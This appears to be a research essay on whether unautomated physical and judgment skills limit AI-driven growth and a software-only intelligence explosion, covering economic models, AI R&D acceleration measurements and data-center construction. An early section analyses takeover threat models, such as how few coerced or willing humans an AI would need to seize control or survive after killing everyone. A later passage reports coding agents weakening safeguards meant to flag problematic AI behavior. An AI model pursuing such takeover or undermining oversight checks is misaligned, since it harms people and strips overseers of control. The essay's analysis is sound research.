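Robot control improved quickly in late 2026, which supports Cotra's view that robot minds were a large part of the problem and can catch up. There is much less evidence against Lee's view of repair and the last 1%, and self-sufficiency requires solving those too. Ten years therefore looks too short for the robot route, though Lee's 50 years may be too long if general robots arrive in the early 2030s. Cotra also considers a route without ordinary robots, in which a superintelligent AI directs laboratory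 work and invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently capable AI would probably find some solution, but thinks it could take decades.

### How many people an AI would need

Cotra is interested in self-sufficiency because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI would need to be self-sufficient before it killed everyone, because it would soon shut down if it couldn't maintain its own power supply. But Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control and keep it while still relying on people for important physical work.

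The number of people an AI needed would then matter a great deal. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. An AI that depended on that many would have to keep a large part of society working for it, and people could resist by refusing to work. If it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, it could rely on willing helpers or people it had coerced. Cotra thinks a population of millions of robots might need only thousands of people. Lee thinks it would need far more, because the remaining tasks are spread over so many places.

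The two imagined worlds carry different risks. An AI with perfect judgment and no robots could direct people through earpieces, even people with no expertise. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. An AI with perfect dexterity and a one-hour limit could not carry out a long plan to seize power. Whether AI could take control therefore depends more on agency, though dexterity matters more to whether it could keep operating after killing everyone.

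Ability alone would not make AI self-sufficient. If people still maintained the power plants by hand, AI would depend on those workers even if it knew how to do the work. Cotra doubts that this dependence would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would want to automate as soon as they could. She would like researchers to count the people needed at each stage of AI production and track how the number changes.

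### Whether better AI would solve both problems

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that progress on agency would largely remove the dexterity constraint. She expects AI to surpass people at AI research within several years. The resulting systems would learn new skills, including operating robots, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Automating physical work would then mainly require building and installing enough machines.

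The robot-control tests of 2026 support part of this argument, because the best general language models overtook the specialized ones overall. But the general models still failed completely at laundry, so general ability doesn't yet carry over to every kind of handling.

Better control also wouldn't fix robots' overheating motors or poor sense of touch. A better model could help design new hardware, but somebody would still have to test and manufacture it. Lee points out that people could adapt the world to clumsy robots, for example by putting bigger knobs on machines. That would make dexterity less important, but it would require replacing a great deal of equipment.

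So agency and dexterity are partly the same constraint when it comes to controlling a robot, but the robot's body is a separate constraint. Once an AI could do a remote job reliably, a company could run more copies of it wherever it had spare chips. If the same AI could also control a robot well enough to do plumbing, the number of plumbers it replaced in the first year would still depend on how many suitable working robots already existed.

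## How unautomated tasks limit economic growth

Until there are enough capable robots, AI could give an economy unlimited legal advice and bookkeeping but no more plumbing than before. The argument's fourth premise is that the tasks left to people limit how much the automated tasks add to economic output. The limit is tighter when more of one kind of work can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

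### Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this kind of limit in 1967 for computers that split a program among many processors. Some steps have to run one after another, so extra processors don't speed them up. If a fraction *f* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*) times faster. Under this rule, called **Amdahl's law**, the gain can never exceed 1/*f*. Suppose an architect spends a quarter of the week on building sites and the rest on drawings. If AI makes the drawings ten times faster, the architect can finish about three times as many projects. If the drawings take no time at all, the architect can finish four times as many.

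**Baumol's cost disease**, named after the economist William Baumol, describes how this problem affects prices. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in 1800. But musicians' wages have risen, because musicians could otherwise take jobs in industries that have become more productive. Concerts therefore cost far more relative to factory goods than they did then. Spending shifts toward the industries that improve slowly, and further progress in the fast-improving ones adds less and less to overall growth.

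Computers seem to fit this pattern. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of US private business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The opposite happened with cloth in the Industrial Revolution. Power looms made it cheaper, and people bought so much more of it that textiles became a larger part of the British economy.

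### An economy with two tasks

Whether AI will be more like computers or cloth depends on the **elasticity of substitution**, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs buyers use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. At zero, buyers need the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below 1, the scarce input limits output. At 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

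Suppose an economy produces only houses, and half its workers design them while the other half build them. The two tasks have equal weight. Let *x* be the amount of design and *y* the amount of building, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is 2/(1/*x* + 1/*y*), which also starts at 1.

Now AI makes design free and unlimited, so 1/*x* falls to zero and output becomes 2*y*. If the designers stay at home, *y* is still 1 and output doubles. If they all become builders, and are as good at it as the others, *y* rises to 2 and output quadruples. Other elasticities give very different results:

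| Elasticity | Output if the designers stop working | Output if they become builders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

If the economy needs design and building in fixed proportions, retraining designers as builders raises output by the same factor as Amdahl's law gives, because the time saved on design goes into building.

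The example also shows the cost disease. At an elasticity of 0.5, if nobody changes jobs, making design 100 times as plentiful raises output to 1.98 and cuts design's share of spending from half to about 1%. Even an unlimited supply of design would raise output only to 2.

### Whether firms can work around missing skills

Economists have not measured the elasticity of substitution between work AI can do and work it can't, so they use related estimates. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that found an elasticity of about 0.3 between capital and labor, and newer studies that found 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these figures as upper bounds for the elasticity between tasks, because firms also give machines new tasks when machines get cheaper, which raises the measured elasticity between capital and labor.

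Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, by Matthew Barnett, uses other evidence and reaches a much higher number. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers mostly fall between 1 and 3, and may be closer to 4 after correcting for publication bias. Barnett also cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when about a third of US workers switched to remote work. GDP fell only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that fall may have come from people who stopped working altogether. Barnett concludes that firms can replace a great deal of in-person work when they have to, as when doctors saw patients by video.

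Using GPT-4o to classify tasks, Barnett finds that 34% of job tasks can be done remotely. He then models a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in the supply of remote workers, assuming that half of the displaced people can move to other work. The effect on US output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily remote work can replace in-person work. With an elasticity of 0.5, which he considers pessimistic, output roughly doubles. With an elasticity of 10 and the other assumptions unchanged, it grows more than tenfold.

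The pandemic is weak evidence for the higher figure. Firms made the easiest jobs remote, while nurses, warehouse workers and supermarket staff kept working in person. Government aid also supported spending. And an elasticity that holds for a small change may not hold for a thousandfold one. Suppose a third of all work is already remote, firms can easily replace another third with remote versions, and they need the last third in fixed proportion to everything else. A study of the easy replacements would find a very high elasticity. But once the first two-thirds cost nothing, output could at most triple, even if everyone moved into the remaining jobs.

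The estimates for skilled and unskilled workers don't show how easily cognitive work can replace physical work either. A company may be able to replace one graduate with two people who didn't go to college, but no amount of tax preparation can replace a plumber's work. For cognitive and physical work as a whole, an elasticity of substitution below 1 seems more plausible to me than 10, but I'm relying on estimates made for other comparisons.

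Barnett is right that firms adapt, and they have more time to adapt to AI than they had in March 2020. Online shops, for example, need far fewer sales assistants than stores do, even without robots that serve customers at a counter. Changes like this raise the elasticity over time. But computers' share of income fell over more than 20 years while firms reorganized their work around computers, so redesign has not removed bottlenecks in the past.

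### Growth when the last tasks are hard to automate

The two-task example leaves out new ideas and further automation. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones included both in a model of AI and growth. In their model, bottlenecks can hold growth back, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones and Tonetti build on this work and try to measure how automation has affected growth so far. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth therefore came from handing more tasks to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, US private business would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

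For this estimate, Jones and Tonetti have to assume that the tasks firms automate next are, on average, ones that people do relatively badly, and they justify this with Moravec's paradox. They also asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

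They then project growth under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. No economy can have infinite income, so the model leaves out some other limit, such as energy.

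In the slower projection, whether the last 3% of tasks can ever be automated makes almost no difference for 75 years. Until then, growth depends on how quickly machines take over the other tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones mainly about this speed. One version of the fast projection has 13% growth in 2040, but the blog's author expects at least 30% because they think automation will come sooner.

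Jones and Tonetti also calculate the effect of making half of today's paid labor, worth a third of GDP, infinitely productive. GDP rises by less than 20% with their elasticity of 0.3, and by 50% with an elasticity of 0.5. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to bottlenecks like these. But both GDP estimates assume that the displaced workers do no other work. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, GDP would rise by about 48% with an elasticity of 0.3. If the stock of buildings and machines doubled too, GDP would reach about 2.4 times its old level.

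Bottlenecks limit AI's effect on growth, but they don't limit the harm it can do in the same way. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damaging a single link in the economy can be very costly, so someone could misuse AI to attack the financial system long before AI can speed up the whole economy.

### What Restrepo assumes about the long run

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from premise 4. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but this doesn't limit growth. Growth then follows computing power, and labor's share of income falls toward zero. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo thinks much of today's work may never be automated because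 it isn't important enough to be worth the computing power.

This follows from the assumption that computing power can do all economically valuable work. If that work includes fixing pipes and wiring houses, premise 4 eventually stops mattering, but premises 1 to 3 concern how long that takes. Restrepo's result describes where the economy ends up but not when it gets there.

### Why Bara's model reaches year 92

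Bara adds Moravec's paradox to Restrepo's model to estimate how long it will take to automate physical work. In Bara's example, computing power has to grow by a factor of 100 million, from 10²² to 10³⁰ operations a year, before machines can take over this work. At about 22% growth a year, this takes 92 years. If computing power tripled every year, the same formula would give log(10⁸)/log(3), or about 17 years.

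The starting point is also doubtful, because the example treats 10²² as the world's AI computing capacity per year, while Bara gives it elsewhere in the note as the capacity per second. The per-second figure is much closer to Erdil's estimate that Nvidia's data center chips matched about four million brains at the end of 2024. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the example starts with far too little computing power. Correcting this moves the date from year 92 to year 6, even at 22% growth.

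Another error, in the opposite direction, is that the example has only a billion hours of labor a year, or about 500,000 full-time workers, while the world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. With both errors corrected, machines take over physical work in about year 50 at 22% growth, or year 9 if computing power triples every year.

Even these dates depend on how much computation a robot needs. Bara's figure of 10²¹ operations for an hour of physical work is about 280 times what a brain would use in that time at 10¹⁵ operations a second. The note cites Erdil's essay on Moravec's paradox for how much computation robots need, but Erdil's estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second is for the human brain. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to build robots.

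The note gives little support to premise 4 because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. In its example, scarce physical work keeps wages up but does not cap output. If computing power tripled every year, output would grow by 73% a year even though people still did all the physical work.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, is a more useful test of partial automation. In its model, AI affects only cognitive work, robotics doesn't advance rapidly, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it helps. Korinek and his colleagues don't say how likely each one is.

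| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

In the extreme scenario, electricians and care workers benefit from Baumol's cost disease. Their work is scarce compared with everything AI produces, so their wages rise by a third. Cognitive workers can't easily switch to these jobs, and overall unemployment reaches 11.9%.

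Having people do all the physical work limits how far output can rise, but the economy can grow very fast before it reaches that limit. Cognitive work accounts for about 37% of GDP in this model. If all of it became free and unlimited, output would rise about 60% with nobody changing jobs, and would roughly quadruple if all the displaced workers moved to other jobs and capital kept pace. Quadrupling would allow about a decade of 15% annual growth, after which growth would slow unless something else improved.

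The extreme scenario also requires 56% more capital by 2030 than there would be without AI. If capital grows less in response to higher returns, the gain in GDP falls from 32% to 21%, and average wages are 9% lower than they would be without AI. Much of that capital is data centers and equipment, which people have to build. The model includes the cost of capital but doesn't account for whether there are enough electricians to install it.

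The model may also understate growth, because it leaves out most of the ways AI research could speed itself up. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a version for general readers, reports that some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress.

### How much work has to stay human

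All these limits depend on how much work people will still have to do, which nobody has measured. Jones and Tonetti try several values for the share of tasks that machines can never do, because they can't determine the right one from past data. Studies of how people spend their time record what people do rather than what they need to do, so they can't substitute for this measurement.

For a 2016 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, observers timed 57 American doctors for 430 hours. The doctors spent 27% of their day face to face with patients and 49% on records and desk work. If only the time with patients had to stay human, each doctor could treat up to 3.7 times as many patients, according to Amdahl's law. If half of each visit goes to questions that an AI could ask beforehand, the limit doubles to 7.4. If doctors also have to spend a tenth of today's working hours checking the AI's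 notes, the limit falls to about 4.3.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by finding the clinics that use the least human time per successfully treated patient, and checking whether that time falls as AI improves. They would have to repeat this for other occupations, since knowing how long it takes to treat a patient is little help in estimating how long it takes to wire a house.

These limits also last only until AI can do the remaining tasks. In the house-building economy, free design doubles or quadruples output while people still do the building. If some of that design work goes into better building robots, the limit starts to rise. How soon that happens depends partly on whether AI can speed up research while it still lacks the skills that may be automated last.

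## Whether AI research can speed up without the late skills

Premise 5 is that AI can't use research as a shortcut to the late skills, either because research itself needs those skills or because progress needs chips, power and buildings that depend on them. Dexterity hardly matters to the first reason, since AI researchers do nearly all their work on a computer. The dispute there is about agency, common sense, and how far thinking can replace experiments.

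### The loop and its condition

Suppose an AI can do everything a researcher at an AI company does, and the company runs many copies of it on the chips it already owns. Some copies find ways to raise **software efficiency**, the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. The same chips can then run more copies or train a smarter successor, which does the next round of research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a small early example in which AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

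The feedback loop doesn't have to accelerate, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up only if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. If it yields less, each doubling takes longer than the last and the takeoff gradually stops.

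In Whitfill and Wu's model, software efficiency *A* improves at the rate θ*A*^φ*F*^λ. Here *F* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects the search for new ideas, and λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort, often called *r*, is then λ/(1 − φ). If AI does all the research, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, *r* makes a large difference to how long a thousandfold gain takes:

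| *r* | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 20 months |

Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, has made the most detailed case for a software-only takeoff. In 2025, its researchers Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put *r* at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. The estimate rests partly on how quickly software for tasks such as image recognition improved as research effort grew. They also expected progress to jump at the start, when a company would suddenly have many times more researchers. If that shortened the first doubling to one month, ten doublings at an *r* of 1.2 would take about six months instead of three years.

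Davidson and Houlden estimated that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Both estimates assume an AI that can do the whole job, and Erdil doubts that such an AI will come early.

### Erdil's three objections

Erdil's first objection, in April 2025, was that a researcher's job is as messy as other remote work and involves far more than writing code and reasoning about results. For example, when a training run behaves strangely, someone has to decide whether the cause is a broken chip, bad data or nothing important, and whether to stop a run that costs thousands of dollars an hour. If AI needs agency and common sense for this, it will automate AI research at about the same time as other remote jobs.

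He also argued that progress needs experiments and data as well as thought. A researcher with an idea for a better training method needs chips to train models with and without it. If a company could do a million times as much thinking but had the same chips, its researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three uses of computing where a shortage could hold back research: running experiments, running the AI researchers themselves, and training the next model. In a software-only takeoff, all three compete for the same chips.

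Erdil's third objection is that most important innovations are useless for small models and help only large ones. People often describe software efficiency instead as a multiplier that makes every model cheaper to train by the same factor. Suppose a new method saves nothing on a model that costs $1,000 to train but 90% on one that costs $100 million. A company that could afford only small experiments would never discover it. And if the stock of chips stopped growing, the scale of the experiments researchers could run to find such methods would stop growing too.

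Erdil still gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months in a row while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He thought such a takeoff had about a 50% chance if his objections were wrong. His 10% estimate therefore implies roughly an 80% chance that they are right, which is high for arguments he called "not very strong".

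### Replies to the objections

One reply to the first objection is that companies can reorganize research around what AI does well. For example, Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that AI systems may not need to write memos about their findings if they can communicate in other ways. AI might also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. And research tolerates failure better than most jobs do, because a team can throw away 99 bad ideas and keep the good one, while a surgeon has to get nearly every operation right.

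Trial and error can make up for poor judgment only if the team has enough computing power to test the bad ideas, and Erdil thinks computing power is scarce. If one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, the researcher needs about five experiments per success. An AI whose ideas work one time in 50 needs about 50 experiments, and so about ten times as much computing power.

Smarter experiments would use less computing power. A researcher can try an idea on a model a thousandth of the usual size and predict from the result how well it will work at full scale, catch a programming error before the run starts, or stop a failing run after an hour. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability to learn from small experiments doesn't change the conditions for a takeoff. But if AI kept getting better at this, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments. Erdil's third objection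 is partly a response to this argument, since small experiments mislead if the best methods work only at large scale.

The other common reply is that Erdil leaves out AIs that are much faster and smarter than people. In his essay, he expects AI to work at about human speed when it first automates remote work. Some critics argue that if every AI researcher thought 50 times more slowly, progress would surely slow down a great deal, so thinking 50 times faster should speed it up a great deal.

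Even if slower thinking would greatly slow research, it doesn't follow that faster thinking would greatly speed it up. Suppose that thinking and computing count equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Slowing thinking by a factor of 50 then cuts research effort to 4% of its old level, but speeding thinking up by the same factor only nearly doubles research effort. Companies choose how to divide their budgets, and they have little reason to keep hiring researchers if the money would do more good spent on chips. It would therefore be less of a coincidence than the critics might suggest if companies had just enough thinking today.

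Greater intelligence is harder to dismiss than greater speed as a way to accelerate AI research, because a smarter researcher may not need to run some experiments, while a faster one still has to wait for the chips to run them. No one knows how much smarter AI would have to be for this to matter, and Erdil's calculations don't cover the question.

### Can researchers replace computing?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research computing and researchers. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending in various years between 2014 and 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy much more computing per employee if it can easily replace people with computing, but hardly any more if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

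Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which means that computing and researchers replace each other easily. But this treats a given amount of computing as equally useful in every year, and researchers need bigger experiments to test ideas for the leading models as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing the amount of computing with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and got −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace large experiments at all.

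The two estimates disagree because, relative to wages, calculations became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive, since models grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies devoted a growing share of their spending to computing. When calculations are getting cheaper, one would expect this if computing could do some of the work of researchers. But if what researchers need is large experiments, companies devoted more of their spending to them even as the price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

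The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, and their headcounts included staff who did no research. Their only figure for how companies divide computing between research and training was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year, which in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong as a result.

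Forethought's case depends heavily on the elasticity. If it's above 1, a takeoff requires only an *r* above 1, and Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 is enough. If it's exactly 1 and computing counts as much as thought, *r* has to exceed 2. If it's below 1, scarce computing limits research effort, and an explosion requires φ to be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find such a high φ implausible because progress would accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

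A limit on research effort can still allow a large speedup, however. As with free design in the house-building economy, unlimited thought would double research effort at an elasticity of 0.5 and multiply it by eight at 0.75. Progress would not accelerate endlessly in either case, but eight times the research effort could bring several years of progress in one year, perhaps enough to work out some of the late skills.

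### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the most direct evidence on Erdil's first objection, because it covers tasks that researchers gave to agents during their work. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate for the shorter tasks.

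If doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, as in METR's data, the agents' 50% time horizon on OpenAI's tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about two and a half hours. That is a doubling roughly every four months, close to the pace METR found for software since 2023. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegated. If they learned to give agents more suitable tasks, the agents improved less than these estimates suggest.

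Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models for users. The 79% figure counts against Erdil's objection, since monitoring a training run seemed like a good example of messy work.

In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing, to keep the agents. This suggests that researchers would miss a given share of their computing more than the same share of their colleagues, which fits Erdil's second objection. But agents can cover for missing colleagues more easily than for missing chips, so the answers might have been different before agents existed.

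### Which skills the failed tasks needed

None of these failures involved dexterity. Some probably involved agency, since agents did worse on longer tasks. But length can't easily explain the difference between monitoring and serving code, because at METR's rate the serving tasks would have to be about 17 times as long as the monitoring tasks.

The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. An agent that monitors a run can compare a few measurements with what normally happens, and a false alarm does little harm. Serving code has to fit into a large existing system and keep thousands of chips busy while requests arrive unpredictably. A fault may appear only under heavy load, long after the agent has finished. An engineer has to anticipate conditions that nobody mentioned and recover from errors that don't show up at once. That takes common sense and agency, although agents may also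 have lacked specialized knowledge of the hardware.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the OpenAI researchers interviewed by the company criticized the agents' research judgment, their sense of which questions are worth pursuing. METR had seen a similar weakness in the tests that models designed for it. Research judgment is like common sense in that nobody can write all of it down, but it takes years to learn and people differ widely in how good they are at it. By Erdil's proxy, AI should therefore master it early, so it doesn't fit well among the late skills.

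AI may already be getting better at coming up with research ideas. The interviewees said the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Agents can also fail in ways that a success rate doesn't measure. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. Whether the cause was poor restraint or poor common sense, a company that delegates research to agents has to check for damage as well as results. People currently do much of that checking.

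### How much of the job that covers

Agents could become excellent at the tasks researchers give them and still leave most of the job undone. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a list that tried to describe the job through more than 60 tasks in six categories. The category for running systems, for example, covers monitoring training runs, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping released models available to users. The US government's database of occupations describes computer research in terms too vague to be useful, such as analyzing problems and developing solutions.

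Epoch AI rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 if AI adds nothing to 5 if it does the task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and the list is more useful for showing tasks that other measures leave out, such as coordinating five projects at once or deciding whether to use a promising training method on a larger model. Epoch AI tried to separate tasks that require such judgment from the rest, because people disagree about how soon AI will do them.

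Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means about the same as a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. By Amdahl's law, doing that 26% instantly would speed up the whole by at most 35%. Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that even instant coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck.

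This limit changes as AI takes over more tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that can't easily replace each other, some of which only people can do. Better AI does the automated tasks more efficiently and also shrinks the share that only people can do. The second effect matters more once the automated tasks take almost no resources. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, halving the human share quadruples the most that a fixed number of researchers can achieve. If AI can't take over a few tasks that need agency or judgment, the human share stops shrinking and this gain ends. The model leaves out limits on computing for experiments and training, so it addresses Erdil's first objection but not his second.

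### Has AI research already sped up?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the loop. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

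That is well above the 35% that Amdahl's law allows for the tasks Claude led in August. Either AI also saves a lot of time on tasks that people lead, Claude's share had grown considerably by October, or something else contributed more than METR thinks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, and it may not apply to work without clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

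The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, had argued in March that self-improvement is real and would bring a year or more of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff.

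A doubled pace is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI must master the late skills before it can do much for AI research. OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that take a person four to eight hours, and if Anthropic's are similar, they sped up research without mastering long-horizon agency. But a doubling is far short of the tenfold speedup in Erdil's forecast, and Anthropic's stock of chips wasn't fixed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though one may appear only after AI has sped up research much more.

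The next few measurements could test Erdil's second objection. If thought and computing count equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, AI can at most double research effort for a given amount of computing. Anthropic may already be close to that limit. If research moved at four times its old pace without faster growth in computing, that would be strong evidence that the limit is higher.

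## Construction labor, power and chips as limits on AI growth

If a company had all the research effort its computing could support, it would need more chips to go faster. People would then have to build data centers to house the chips, power plants to run them and eventually factories to make more. The second half of premise 5 is that this work is too slow for a research-led takeoff. It takes skills that AI may automate last, which electricians and pipefitters have and robots mostly don't, so the pace depends on how many people companies can hire and how long they wait for equipment and permission.

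### From empty land to running chips

A data center developer needs a site with permits, a source of power, a building, electrical and cooling equipment, and chips. Crews can work on several of these at once. GlobeSt (2026) reports that the very large sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation.

| Stage | Typical time in the US | At Abilene, Texas |
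|---|---|---|
| Permits | Days to years, depending on the place | Six days for a gas power plant |
| Power | One to four years, and up to seven in some places | 13 months from ordering turbines to a finished 360-megawatt plant |
| Building shell | 18 to 24 months | About six months for the first building |
| Electrical work, cooling and racks | About five months after the roof is on | About nine months for the first building |
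| Chips | Overlaps with the stage above | About three months from first delivery to a full building |

Estimates of the wait for power vary most. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites the property firm JLL's estimate of a four-year average wait. *Data Center Labor Shortage* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites the consultancy Turner & Townsend's estimate that utility connections typically take one to two years. In Northern Virginia, the wait has grown from two years to as much as seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The five months for electrical work and cooling is an assumption that Epoch AI uses to date sites from satellite images.

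A determined company can sometimes get a computing cluster running much faster than expected. xAI reportedly set up its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days after hearing it would take two years, though it used an existing factory building.

### One site from start to finish

The developer Crusoe built Stargate Abilene for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first of eight buildings was fully running 16 months later. Four were running by May 2026 and six by September. Epoch AI estimates that all eight were running by November 1, 29 months after the start. The site has 824 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and cost about $31 billion. Its computing power equals that of about a million H100 chips or, by Erdil's estimate, a million human brains.

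Crusoe had hoped to finish sooner. Data Center Dynamics reported that the company planned to switch on the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and complete the rest by mid-2026. It isn't clear which stage caused the delay. Cleanview reports that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

Crusoe built its own gas plant to avoid waiting for the grid, but this may not have saved time. Amazon started building a grid-powered data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at around the same time. The New Carlisle site passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Crusoe's Abilene site had about a fifth as much power.

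The workforce at Abilene grew quickly. Crusoe (2025) said in March 2025 that about 2,000 people worked there each day. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) gives a later figure of more than 5,600, which may not be the peak. Rosendin, the electrical contractor, told the construction publisher ACP that its workforce at Abilene peaked at about 1,800. Rosendin brought workers from 37 states to its West Texas sites.

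### Electricians and pipefitters

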